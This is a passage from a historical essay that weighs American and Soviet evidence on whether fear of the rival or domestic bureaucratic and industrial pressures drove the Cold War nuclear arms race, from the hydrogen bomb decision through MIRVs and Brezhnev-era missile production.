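The choice of targets affected the cost of nuclear forces. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a force designed to deter by threatening Soviet cities would cost $111.2 billion from 1979 to 2000, in 1978 dollars. Adding the ability to strike back at Soviet silos within minutes would cost another $25.2 billion with mobile MX missiles, or $28.7 billion with Trident II submarine missiles. Using cruise missiles on bombers to strike the silos more slowly would add $14.3 billion.

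Nobody has a comparable total for the Soviet Union. The Pentagon estimated that in 1978 the Soviet Union devoted 3.3 times as many resources to strategic forces as the United States did. Excluding air and missile defences and the weapons aimed at Europe and Asia, the ratio was about 1.5. Both ratios are based on what it would have cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet forces at American prices and wages, so they are a poor measure of the burden on the Soviet economy.

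The usual measure of that burden is all military spending as a share of national product. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet share, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so because it had concluded that Soviet industry was much less efficient at making weapons than it had supposed, not because it had found twice as many weapons. For the 1980s it settled on about 15–17 percent. The American share in the late 1970s was about 5 percent.

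### Testing action and reaction with statistics

Several scholars have tried to settle the argument by fitting equations like Richardson's to American and Soviet military budgets, usually with annual figures from about 1950. A positive estimate for k, which measures the reaction to the rival's arms, counts as evidence for action-reaction.

Studies disagree about whether the superpowers armed in response to each other. In *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) found little support for an arms race model and concluded that domestic politics and economics explained spending better. In *Differential Paths to Parity*, Ward (1984) included weapons stocks as well as budgets and found that the superpowers did react to each other.

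Part of the trouble is that both series trend over time. In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of random series that wandered independently, regressed one on the other, and found an apparently significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Two military budgets that both grow with their economies can appear related in the same way, even if neither government is responding to the other. Later statistical methods guard against this, but they need long series, and there are only about 40 annual observations from the Cold War.

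The Soviet figures are less reliable because Moscow's published defence budget was not credible and researchers had to use Western estimates, including those that the CIA doubled in 1976. The corrected estimates also do not show what an American government believed at the time, which is all it could have reacted to.

Even with perfect data, a regression could support or contradict the action-reaction theory of the arms race, depending on which measure it used. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American strategic budgets fell as Soviet ones rose, which seems to contradict the theory. Over the same period, offensive warheads rose on both sides, which seems to support it.

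### Do arms races end in war?

Other researchers have compared many arms races to see whether they lead to war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 to see whether both sides had rapidly built up their forces beforehand. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) recoded the evidence. It counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year over three years, and it avoided splitting large wars into many pairs of countries.

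| | Disputes with a race | Ended in war | Disputes without a race | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of Wallace's result came from the two world wars, each of which he counted many times. Diehl's version had only 12 races left, so one more or one fewer war would change the percentage considerably.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Susan Sample, 1997) compared the two codings and found that build-ups did make escalation to war more likely, though the link was much weaker after 1945 and between nuclear powers. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, 2005) identified races among rival states, whether or not they were already in a dispute, and found that races raised the chance of both disputes and wars. *Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Michael Findley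 and Diehl, 2011) found that the link depends on the rivalry in which the race takes place.

The hardest problem, as that last finding suggests, is that states arm against countries they expect to fight, so hostility can cause both the weapons and the war. The association between arms races and war is probably real for conventional weapons before 1945, but it is unclear how much of it is causal, and it can't be used to estimate the probability of war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Very few pairs of nuclear powers have raced, and the largest such race ended without a war between the two rivals.

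## American records: why Washington kept building

Declassified papers show that American officials expressed fear of the Soviet Union to one another before deciding on the hydrogen bomb, the build-up of the 1950s, the Minuteman missiles and MIRVs. That fear explains the decision to build the hydrogen bomb much better than it explains the other decisions.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Tensions were already high. Moscow had blockaded Berlin in 1948 and Mao's army had taken Peking early in 1949, as Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort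 to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. In his memorandum, quoted in an essay in The New York Review of Books, he called such an effort "the way to stay ahead". Within weeks the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, were lobbying for a crash programme.

The commission turned to its nine scientific advisers, eight of whom met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet had a workable design. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a bomb within five years, but that only a full test could prove it worked. If it did, only the carrying capacity of a ship or aircraft would limit its power. In the same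 report, the members asked for a study of new plants to make more bomb material and for more work on tactical atomic weapons, as they did not object to nuclear weapons in general.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union used such a bomb, they argued, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop such weapons. They argued that it could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

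The three camps in effect weighed the same possible outcomes differently. Oppenheimer's group thought holding back was better whatever Moscow did. Fermi and Rabi preferred mutual restraint and thought detection could make it safe enough. The bomb's advocates thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be so bad that little else mattered.

The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States, and that by 1956 a Super programme might let American forces destroy little more area in retaliation than extra fission bombs would. They warned that as few as ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, although Strauss soon reported that new studies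 put the number at many hundreds. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, feared that renouncing the weapon would give Moscow a potential monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence in the United States. Even so, both men wanted to try secret talks with the Soviet government first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that a Soviet thermonuclear monopoly would be "intolerable", and that American abstention would not stop others from developing the weapon. They also wanted it because it would be the most powerful offensive weapon known and promised more destruction from the same supply of ore, reasons that would have applied without any Soviet bomb. Two days later, Strauss (1949) argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that it was unwise to give up any weapon an enemy was likely to have. He warned that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might be nearly finished,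 and that a "government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds.

These papers cite no evidence of an actual Soviet project. Their writers inferred one from Soviet competence and from how widely physicists knew the principle. Acting Secretary of Defense William Foster still reasoned this way after the American programme had made progress. In a letter that the State Department has published, he wrote that "we can only assume" the Russians might be as far along as the Americans.

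Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal for a joint recommendation, but by 19 January 1950 he had already decided that the Chiefs' position made good sense. He met the three men on 31 January for seven minutes. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The story comes from Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson. In an interview almost forty years later, Arneson recalled that the four State Department officials most involved did not need to persuade one another. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered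 an all-out effort.

Domestic pressure hurried Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into it, though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. The main reason he gave was still fear, mostly of lacking a weapon that the Soviets had, and his advisers gave the same reason in private. The bomb's advocates did not show that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would destroy America's ability to retaliate, and Oppenheimer's group had given reasons to think it would not.

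York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited. Even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, it would have had time to develop an equivalent weapon, and its far larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it in the meantime. That Soviet device was a large fission bomb boosted with some fusion fuel, and the first Soviet two-stage weapon came in 1955, three years after the American one. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but argues that no president could have survived politically after holding back and then watching Moscow succeed.

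Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did not think Moscow would have held back if Washington had. In a passage that EncycloSearch reproduces, he wrote that any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, would have looked like either a clever feint or stupidity. Eisenhower and Sagdeev, in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, note that Sakharov felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in the American dispute, which embarrassed many of his admirers. He knew the Soviet weapons programme from inside, but in 1949 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was judging only a renunciation by one side.

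A mutual ban on thermonuclear tests would have been a different offer from unilateral American restraint. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the instruments that had just detected the Soviet atomic test could have detected violations. Neither country could have been sure that its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing such a ban, but nobody asked them to develop the idea, and nobody presented it to Truman. Sakharov's judgement is therefore strong evidence against Oppenheimer's hope that Moscow would follow an American example, but much weaker evidence about whether Stalin would have accepted a mutual ban.

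### NSC-68 and the arsenal of the 1950s

On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. Lilienthal had hoped such a review would delay the bomb. Instead, it produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which reached Truman in April 1950 and is the best-known American statement of the Cold War as a long global struggle.

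NSC-68, drafted under Paul Nitze, projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union reached that number about a year later than projected. The paper called for a rapid build-up of all American forces, including more and stronger atomic weapons, and for larger conventional forces so that the country would depend less on the bomb. It did not include a cost estimate. Truman hesitated until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and over the next three years military spending nearly quadrupled.

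President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the country could not afford this for long. He cut the army and relied more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than divisions. So a document that was prompted by fear of Soviet bombs and argued for less dependence on nuclear weapons led within a few years to greater dependence on them, largely to save money.

By 1960 the American stockpile was more than eleven times the size of the Soviet one. Some of the American weapons were meant to offset the Soviet army in Europe, which was much larger than NATO's. Even allowing for that, it is hard to explain more than 18,000 warheads as a response to anything the Soviet Union had built.

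Norris gives three causes for the growth and variety of the arsenal. One was rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear missions. The air force adopted 52 types of warhead, the navy 35, the army 26 and the marines 15, with some types shared. In 1956 and 1957 General Gavin, who later complained of pressure from arms manufacturers, told Congress that the army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, with 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defence and 20,000 to support allies. He expected a field army to use up to 423 in a single day of intense fighting. In 1958 some naval officers spoke of 100 Polaris submarines, and the navy eventually got 41. The air force bought nearly 5,000 nuclear bombers between 1945 and the end of the century.

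Norris's second cause was the belief that better technology could make the United States secure. The hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer ranges and greater accuracy each seemed to offer an advantage, but the Soviet Union eventually matched them all. Each time, American planners had to counter a weapon that their own country had introduced.

The last cause was what Norris calls a "hyperactive" definition of deterrence. Officials took preventing a Soviet attack to mean keeping very large forces ready to fire at almost any moment. For years bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols around the clock, until accidents in Spain and Greenland led the air force to stop in 1968. Officials could also use deterrence to justify nearly any purchase. In 1979 and 1980 they insisted that the country's security required 200 MX missiles, which crews would shuttle among 4,600 shelters in the deserts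 of Nevada and Utah. The air force never built the shelters, and Norris's list of purchases includes only 134 MX missiles.

Norris does not say how much each cause contributed, and his lecture is a historian's judgement more than a test of competing theories. But the service requests are strong evidence for domestic causes. Gavin was counting the weapons that American units might fire, so a different Soviet stockpile would barely have changed his total. Fear led Washington to fund the build-up of the 1950s, but the number of warheads depended more on how the services divided the money and on the appeal of cheap firepower.

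### The Minuteman number

John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 claiming that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. By September 1961 his officials knew from satellite photographs that it was well ahead. Kennedy and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, still expanded the Minuteman missile programme, which suggests that it was not a response to Soviet missiles already in place. In late 1964 the Johnson administration fixed the force at 1,000.

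General Thomas Power, who commanded the air force's strategic bombers and missiles, had personally suggested 10,000 missiles to Kennedy, according to Norris. Yet many air force officers were lukewarm about missiles, which took money from bombers. McNamara was also refusing to put their new bomber, the B-70, into full production, but the officers had powerful allies in Congress. In March 1962 the House Armed Services Committee under Carl Vinson tried to order the administration to spend $491 million on the B-70, and Kennedy had to talk Vinson out of it.

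Some of Kennedy's advisers thought even 1,000 missiles were far too many. The journalist David Halberstam writes in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House aides argued 450 Minuteman missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was proposing. McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, McNamara said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

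Halberstam's story is second-hand, and McNamara gave other reasons elsewhere. When he advised Kennedy in December 1962 to buy twice what was needed, he said the country could not risk having too few. Kennedy asked whether the extra missiles would deter. Arms Control Wonk quotes McNamara as replying that they were mainly for deterrence but would also "give ourselves the confidence" that the United States had it. He said this in private, so he was not simply trying to impress Congress.

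Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave his fullest explanation of the American build-up in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many more within several years. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not be certain, so he insured against the possibility with a major build-up of Minuteman and Polaris missiles. He admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one, since Soviet planners must have feared that the United States was heading for a first-strike capability.

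This is the security dilemma as Jervis later described it, recounted here by a participant describing his own role. It shows that fear can drive a race even when the rival is far behind, because weapons take years to build and planners arm against the rival's future force. Uncertainty about Soviet plans justified building some missiles as insurance, but it could have justified 450 or 2,000. The figure of 1,000 was lower than the air force wanted and higher than White House aides thought necessary, and Norris goes further and calls all such numbers arbitrary. Fear explains why the government kept building Minuteman missiles after the missile gap vanished, but the number it chose was largely the result of bargaining in Washington.

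### Missile defence and MIRVs

In the early 1960s American intelligence detected work on missile defences around Moscow, and in November 1964 the Soviet army paraded a large interceptor missile through Red Square. A second network, which American analysts named after Tallinn in Estonia, looked as though it might cover much of the western Soviet Union. If these defences worked, American missiles that survived a Soviet attack might not reach their targets.

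MIRVs offered a way to overwhelm missile defenses. Suppose that 100 interceptors protect a city and that each can destroy one incoming warhead. They could stop an attack by 80 single-warhead missiles. If the same 80 missiles carried three warheads each, 240 would arrive and at least 140 would get through. The defender would need another 140 interceptors to stop them all, even though the attacker had added no missiles. Officials used this action-reaction argument to defend MIRVs in public throughout the late 1960s.

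It was also incomplete. The Polaris A-3, which entered service in 1964, carried three warheads that fell in a pattern around one target. These could exhaust interceptors, and so could decoys, but neither required a missile that could send each warhead to a different place. That ability is most useful for hitting more targets, and in 1968 the Pentagon told a Senate committee that MIRVs had begun for that purpose. Planners in 1961 and 1962 had found that they had more aim points than Minuteman missiles. Officials saw only later that the same idea would help against missile defences.

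Several groups therefore wanted MIRVs for different reasons. The air force could target more Soviet silos and bases. The navy gained a better missile, Poseidon, and a larger share of the strategic mission. McNamara could limit the force to 1,000 Minutemen by arguing that each would soon do the work of several. All of them could also point to Soviet defences, a reason that Congress and the public could easily accept.

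The Soviet defences turned out to be modest. By the end of the 1960s most analysts had concluded that the Tallinn network was meant to shoot down aircraft, and the Moscow system had only 64 launchers. The American programme did not shrink to match. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs could carry three warheads each, and 31 submarines received 16 Poseidon missiles each, with about ten warheads typically on each missile. Together, the new missiles could strike about 6,600 separate targets, compared with about 1,050 for the same number of older missiles.

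Supporters could reply that missiles take years to build and that the Soviet Union might expand its defences in the meantime. Soviet ICBMs were also multiplying quickly, which gave planners more silos to aim at. These concerns were real, but they meant that the programme could continue whatever happened to the defence that had justified it. By August 1968, when the air force and navy first flight-tested their MIRVed missiles, contractors and both services had put years of work into them. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual halt to new strategic deployments, but the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert that August.

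George Rathjens was a political scientist who had served on Pentagon science panels. In 1969 he argued in *Scientific American*, as Arms Control Wonk reports, that the two sides could not curb the race without reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions and capabilities. His argument fits the start of the MIRV programme but fits its later stage less well, because by 1970 Washington knew more about Soviet defences than it had in 1965 and went ahead anyway.

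The American missile defence had a similar history. By the end of 1966 the Joint Chiefs were unanimously asking for a missile defence system, and leading senators agreed. McNamara opposed it because he expected Moscow to cancel it out. In January 1967 he brought a group of current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs to President Johnson, and they also opposed it. Johnson faced an election the next year and did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

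The result was McNamara's San Francisco speech, in which he said that the United States would willingly pay more than $40 billion for an impenetrable shield, but that nobody knew how to build one. He then announced a light system against China, which was to cost about $5 billion. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, later explained this as a compromise that let Johnson avoid overruling either his Secretary of Defense or the Chiefs, and let supporters of a bigger system treat the small one as a first instalment.

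In March 1969 President Nixon gave much the same equipment a new main purpose, protecting Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack. The Senate let the plan go ahead that August by a single vote. Officials who choose a weapon to meet a threat should not end up keeping the weapon and changing the threat. Of all the American decisions, this one is the clearest evidence for domestic causes. The evidence on MIRVs is more mixed. The public argument for them rested on fear, but the programme kept going because of the wish to cover more targets and the interests of the two services.

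### The Pentagon's own verdict

In 1981 the historians and political scientists Ernest May, John Steinbruner, Thomas Wolfe and Alfred Goldberg completed a classified history of the nuclear arms race up to 1972 for the Secretary of Defense. They concluded that neither country had built its strategic forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence". They wrote that no sweeping generalisation fitted the detailed sequence of events.

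Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote this verdict as evidence that American programmes did not drive the arms race. It does count against a simple cycle in which each American weapon produced a Soviet one. But in the same passage May and his colleagues also reject the main alternatives to action-reaction, "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of technology, as general explanations. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries' forces influenced each other, but dispute that the United States led and the Soviet Union followed.

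The American decisions fit this verdict. Truman reacted to a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union might build, and McNamara to missiles that it might deploy. The MIRV programme began because the United States had too few missiles for its target list. Officials later justified it as a response to a Soviet missile defence, and it continued after that justification had gone. A statistical test for an American response to each year's Soviet forces would miss most of this.

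Official papers are also a biased record of motives, because people wrote them to win arguments, and deterrence was the argument that worked. An officer who wanted a bigger budget and one who feared a surprise attack would both have written that the country needed more missiles to deter Moscow. Historians learned of the most revealing remarks, such as McNamara's about Congress and Truman's about the Russians, from people who repeated them later.

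Secrecy limited what officials could write down. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner in 1949, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had when he advised on whether it needed a more powerful one. If nobody raised an option, such as a thermonuclear test ban, there is no file explaining why the government didn't pursue it. American papers also record only what Washington believed about Soviet intentions. Soviet records are needed to examine whether Moscow was reacting to American weapons and whether it would have answered restraint with restraint.

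## Soviet records and interviews: why Moscow kept building

Soviet evidence about the arms race is thinner than American evidence, especially for the later years. Historians have read many Soviet papers from the 1940s and 1950s, but *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) found that documents dated after 1963 were almost impossible to obtain. Much of the evidence for the years when the Soviet arsenal grew fastest comes from the memories of retired officials.

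### Stalin's bomb

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943, with help from spies inside the American one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a national priority under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief. According to a second-hand account in the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin told the people in charge that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance, and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger.

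In Holloway's account, Stalin saw the American bomb mainly as a political danger. He did not expect an attack soon, but he expected Washington to use its nuclear monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace. He wanted a Soviet bomb both for safety and for the standing of a victorious great power. He acted unimpressed in public while secretly spending heavily on the project, even though the country had just lost about 27 million people in the war. The bomb Soviet scientists tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

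Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb also began before Truman's decision to build one. By 1948 a group of physicists that included Andrei Sakharov was studying designs, partly because spies had reported American interest in the Super. Lewis Strauss had guessed correctly that a Soviet project existed, though it was far from finished. Holloway, like Sakharov, thinks American restraint probably would not have stopped it.

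### Khrushchev's bluff and the missiles in Cuba

After Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but the Soviet Union built only a handful of launch pads for its first ICBM because the missile was so large and awkward. An American attack would have arrived long before the Soviet missiles of the early 1960s were ready to launch. General Andrian Danilevich, who joined the General Staff in 1964, told Hines that fuelling them took five or six hours and fitting the warhead took two or three more.

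Khrushchev used the bluff to pressure the West over Berlin, and in 1960 he cited his missiles as a reason to cut the army by 1.2 million men. The boasts fed the American belief in a missile gap, which helped Kennedy win support for a build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first.

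In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. He had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from there. In his memoirs he said that his main aim was to protect Cuba from an American invasion, a reasonable fear after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Historians still disagree about how much each motive counted. Soviet troops with short-range weapons might have been enough to deter an invasion, so the choice of missiles that could hit Washington suggests that nuclear inferiority mattered a great deal.

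After Khrushchev backed down over Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to Moscow again. By 1970, according to archival figures that Podvig published, the Soviet Union had about 1,250 modern ICBMs, 982 of them the light UR-100, known in the West as the SS-11. The humiliation over Cuba probably strengthened support for this build-up, but the build-up had already begun. Moscow had ordered the development of a new heavy missile, the R-36 or SS-9, in April 1962, six months before the crisis.

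### What the officials remembered

The fullest testimony about the Brezhnev years comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a study the contractor BDM completed for the Pentagon in 1995. Its director, John Hines, began interviewing in Moscow in 1990 and also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis. The second volume contains interviews with 21 Soviet officers, officials and analysts, and with seven Americans. Burr and Savranskaya published the study with a summary of its findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

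The Soviet witnesses included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; Iurii Mozzhorin, who had run the main missile research institute for 30 years; and Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry. Hines tried to interview each witness separately and ask everyone the same questions. He met some of them several times over three or four years before they trusted him.

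Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this belief partly on Soviet tests. Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff set off buried explosives near full-scale missile silos to simulate nuclear explosions on the ground. Vitalii Tsygichko, an analyst who took part, told Hines that in some soils a blast a kilometre away could push a whole silo up three metres. One explosion would usually disable two silos if they were less than two kilometres apart.

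Satellite photographs then showed American silos with little overhead cover, close to one another and to their control centres. The Soviet General Staff concluded that Washington could not expect these missiles to survive an attack and must therefore intend to fire them first. American planners did not see their silos this way because they counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible from space, whereas Soviet planners considered an attack successful if the missile could not be launched within hours.

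By the Soviet reasoning, Soviet silos looked even more like part of a first-strike force than American silos did. Kataev's figures imply that in the late 1960s Soviet silos could withstand only a tenth of the blast pressure that American ones could.

The witnesses also said that Moscow had sought more ICBMs than the United States because it feared falling behind. They thought Washington was determined to keep its lead, and that the Soviet Union would soon face a serious gap if it stopped trying to overtake the United States. Land-based missiles were also cheaper than the alternatives, and Soviet geography made submarines harder to deploy. Danilevich and others regarded the nuclear balance as inherently unstable, since greater accuracy or a new type of warhead could upset it within a few years. On that view, parity was temporary, and reaching it gave Moscow little reason to stop building.

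### Missiles the services had not ordered

Fear explains less well why Soviet factories produced so many missiles. Kataev recalled that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a large missile plant, once asked Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, Makarov replied, "But if you don't, how will I feed the working class?" Ustinov took the missiles, although the army did not need them.

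Soviet armed services could not simply refuse such offers. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms ministries, strongly influenced what factories made, and the party department where Kataev worked favoured higher output. Khrushchev had often cancelled weapons, but Brezhnev disliked disappointing anyone. In 1976 Brezhnev appointed as minister of defence Ustinov, who had spent most of his career managing the arms industry. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that the military eventually realised it had been "taken over by the enemy".

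The results were wasteful. General Nikolai Kravets, who worked on missile procurement, said that the Soviet Union had at one time fielded up to 12 types of ICBM. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed a technical committee of the missile forces, repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov worried about unemployment. By Kataev's account, the navy at times had four to eight full sets of missiles for its submarines, when one and a half would have been plenty.

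The arms industry could make the country safer by building a weapon that the military did not want. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau proposed mobile missiles in the early 1960s, because an attacker cannot aim even accurate warheads at a launcher without knowing where it is. Marshal Andrei Grechko, defence minister from 1967 to 1976, cancelled the programme and disbanded the committee that had supported it. According to Gareev, the arms industry later overruled the ministry and got mobile missiles built.

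Hines concluded that Soviet designers mostly followed American advances in technology, including MIRVs, while the volume of production depended mainly on the needs of Soviet industry. If he is right, the action-reaction theory explains the kinds of weapons Moscow built much better than the number it built.

### The "small civil war"

In the late 1960s Soviet soldiers, designers and politicians argued so fiercely over the future of the missile force that participants called it the "small civil war". The existing missiles stood in silos that could withstand only about 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, twice normal air pressure. Few would have survived an American attack, so they were useful mainly if Moscow fired first. The Soviet Union had to choose between building more such missiles and spending the money on stronger silos and missiles able to retaliate.

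Grechko, a cavalry commander in the Second World War, preferred more launchers to stronger silos. He said that waiting to retaliate would repeat the mistake of 1941, when Germany caught the Soviet Union by surprise. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy defence minister said the money for stronger silos would buy 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin, who favoured the silos, replied that building launchers out of wood would get the ministry even more of them.

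The argument reached its peak in July 1969, when Brezhnev gathered 50 or 60 generals, ministers, designers and scientists in a forest clearing above Yalta. Two designers presented rival missiles with multiple warheads. Grechko supported Vladimir Chelomei, who offered six warheads and less protection. Ustinov, then the party secretary for the arms industry, supported Yangel, who offered four warheads and a missile better able to survive an attack.

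General Igor Illarionov, Ustinov's aide, took notes. He told Hines that Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, made the most important argument. Keldysh said that choosing a missile meant choosing a strategy, and that some people still hoped in vain to destroy the enemy with a single blow. He argued that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter the United States from striking first.

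Brezhnev called a break and angrily asked Ustinov and Grechko why they had not settled the matter beforehand. He then approved both missiles. Keldysh and Ustinov drafted the accompanying policy paper, which made retaliation the aim. When an official brought it to Grechko's country house for his signature, the marshal left by the back door and stayed away for several hours.

The Soviet Union ended up with a force of MIRVed missiles in hardened silos. Yangel's missile became the SS-17 and Chelomei's became the SS-19. Moscow also deployed the heavy SS-18, which at first usually carried eight warheads. By 1979 even Chelomei's missiles stood in silos 15 to 50 times as strong as the old ones. Podvig found that Moscow had chosen these three missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos. This supports what the witnesses said about the industry's influence.

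### How retaliation looked from Washington

MIRVs made sense for retaliation because each surviving missile could do more damage. A force of 200 surviving missiles can retaliate with 200 warheads if each carries one, or 1,200 if each carries six. Podvig estimates that in 1979 Moscow could expect slightly more than 200 of its MIRVed missiles to survive.

If the Soviet Union fired first, however, the same missiles could target every American silo twice. The United States could use satellites to count the missiles and see the new silos, but not to learn why Moscow had built them. Soviet engineers had also cut the launch time from 20 or 30 minutes to about one minute, so that missiles could leave before enemy warheads landed. Many American analysts took this as preparation for striking first. Some also thought that the surplus missiles in storage were reloads for a long nuclear war.

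Podvig's best evidence against the view that the Soviet Union was preparing a first strike comes from the new missiles' design and an upgrade the government shelved. The missiles were designed to be ready for launch within three minutes of an attack on their silos, and underground nuclear tests were used to check whether their electronics would survive radiation. These features matter much less to a country that plans to fire first. Between 1978 and 1980, Soviet engineers flight-tested a guided warhead that would have greatly improved the missiles' chances of destroying enemy silos. The government shelved it in 1980, although a planner preparing a first strike would have wanted it badly.

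Washington's fear still had some basis. The Soviet military wanted the option of pre-emption, which meant attacking once it saw the United States preparing to strike. Brezhnev renounced this in 1980, but Hines thinks the military never fully gave it up. The plan that came out of the "small civil war" called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, or about six for every American silo. This set a limit on the build-up, but it would hardly have made an American official who saw the plan feel safe.

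### How far to trust the evidence

The witnesses were describing events from up to 30 years earlier, and some of their memories were wrong. Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported on the American MX missile in about 1963. Hines objected that the programme dated from the 1970s, but Kataev would not change his mind. Illarionov remembered both designs at Yalta as complete, but according to Kataev's papers, their development began in 1970.

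The witnesses also had reasons to tell the story as they did. The officers could blame industry for the arms race, and the people they criticised most, Grechko, Brezhnev and Ustinov, were all dead. Kataev and Viktor Surikov, a former missile official, helped arrange several interviews and gave interviews themselves. Their institute recorded some of the other interviews without Hines.

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with it. He noted in his covering memorandum that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that Marshall was not convinced that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces.

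The interviews partly support his doubts. Kalashnikov said he had argued against putting nuclear warheads on battlefield missiles but failed because industry dictated what the forces received. Gareev said that the General Staff had liked the idea and that soldiers and industrialists had no serious disagreement about it. At Yalta the defence ministry wanted the missile with more warheads. Industry's influence probably explains the duplicate designs and the missiles in storage, but many officers also wanted a very large force.

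The documents support the overall account better than its details. Podvig's research confirms the shift towards retaliation, and he concludes that the inertia of the military-industrial complex was the main force behind the build-up. However, his principal source is Kataev's private collection of copied official papers and notes made at the time. These are more reliable than memories, but Kataev, himself one of the main witnesses, chose what to keep. Podvig's strongest evidence is the hardware, because the stronger silos and radiation tests do not depend on anyone's account of Soviet motives.

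### Superiority and status

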